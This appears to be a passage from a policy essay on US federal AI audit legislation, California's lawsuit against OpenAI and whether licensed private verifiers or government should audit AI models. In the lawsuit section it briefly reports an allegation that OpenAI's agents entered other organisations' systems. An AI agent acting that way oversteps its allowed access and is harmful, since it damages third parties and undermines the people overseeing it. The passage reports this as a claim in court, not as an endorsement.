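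CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. A national rule might also suit large developers because it could displace state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the package the bill came from would override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. According to the office of Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. States would then have less power to act if federal enforcement was weak.

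In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. This is a good point because an auditor who arrives after a training run can check only what somebody chose to save.

In September Jay Obernolte, the bill's main sponsor, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

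### California's suit against OpenAI

California used older laws against OpenAI without waiting for an audit regime. In October the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company for information, and on 16 November he sued. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law by misleading people about its safety and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community.

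The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. By mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims.

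The suit also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents and fined the two named OpenAI organisations for each, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could reach a much larger figure if it counted every person whom OpenAI had misled. An order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more in either case.

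OpenAI itself had reported the figure of 80 to the attorney general's office, and not all the incidents were attacks on other organisations. The public learned the number because a state investigated, but the case could discourage companies from voluntarily recording or reporting problems. Texas A&M's fine, by contrast, encouraged reporting because it punished a failure to report. A court could preserve that incentive by being more lenient when problems are disclosed promptly.

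Bonta sued even though California stands to lose a lot of money if AI companies leave. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital linked to the industry in 2026, half of it connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit is some evidence that governments won't always protect a profitable industry, though suing after a famous attack is easier to justify politically than routine inspection.

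### Who should do a public duty

Supporters of licensed private auditors argue that a government agency would be too slow and would struggle to hire the right people. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the licensing model, says AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislators can write rules. It wants the law to set the goal and competing verifiers to keep improving the tests. Verifiers would have a reason to do good work because the government could revoke their licences if their judgements proved unreliable.

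That threat is weaker for rare disasters than for common failures. Suppose that companies approved by a careful verifier have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and companies approved by a careless one have a 1% chance. After ten years, the probability that the careless verifier still has a clean record is

0.99^10 ≈ 90%

The careful verifier's chance of a clean record is 99%, so a clean record barely distinguishes careful verifiers from careless ones. A regulator would have to judge verifiers by re-checking their work, as in Gujarat, because waiting for results would take too long and allow too much harm. Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

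Opponents object that licensing hands a public duty to private firms. Joseph Miller, founder of the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that "we need government to lead on it" because the companies probably won't take strong enough measures otherwise. As with research on dangerous viruses, experts have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the public can't vote out an audit firm. If developers choose among competing verifiers, some verifiers will be tempted to compete on leniency, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

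The two positions can be partly combined. A government could set the acceptable level of risk, compel access and assign the auditors, while private specialists do the testing. Verifiers could then compete on the quality of their methods without having to win over the companies they judge. But the government would still need enough skilled staff to tell a good audit from a bad one, and the shortage of such people is a major reason licensing is attractive.
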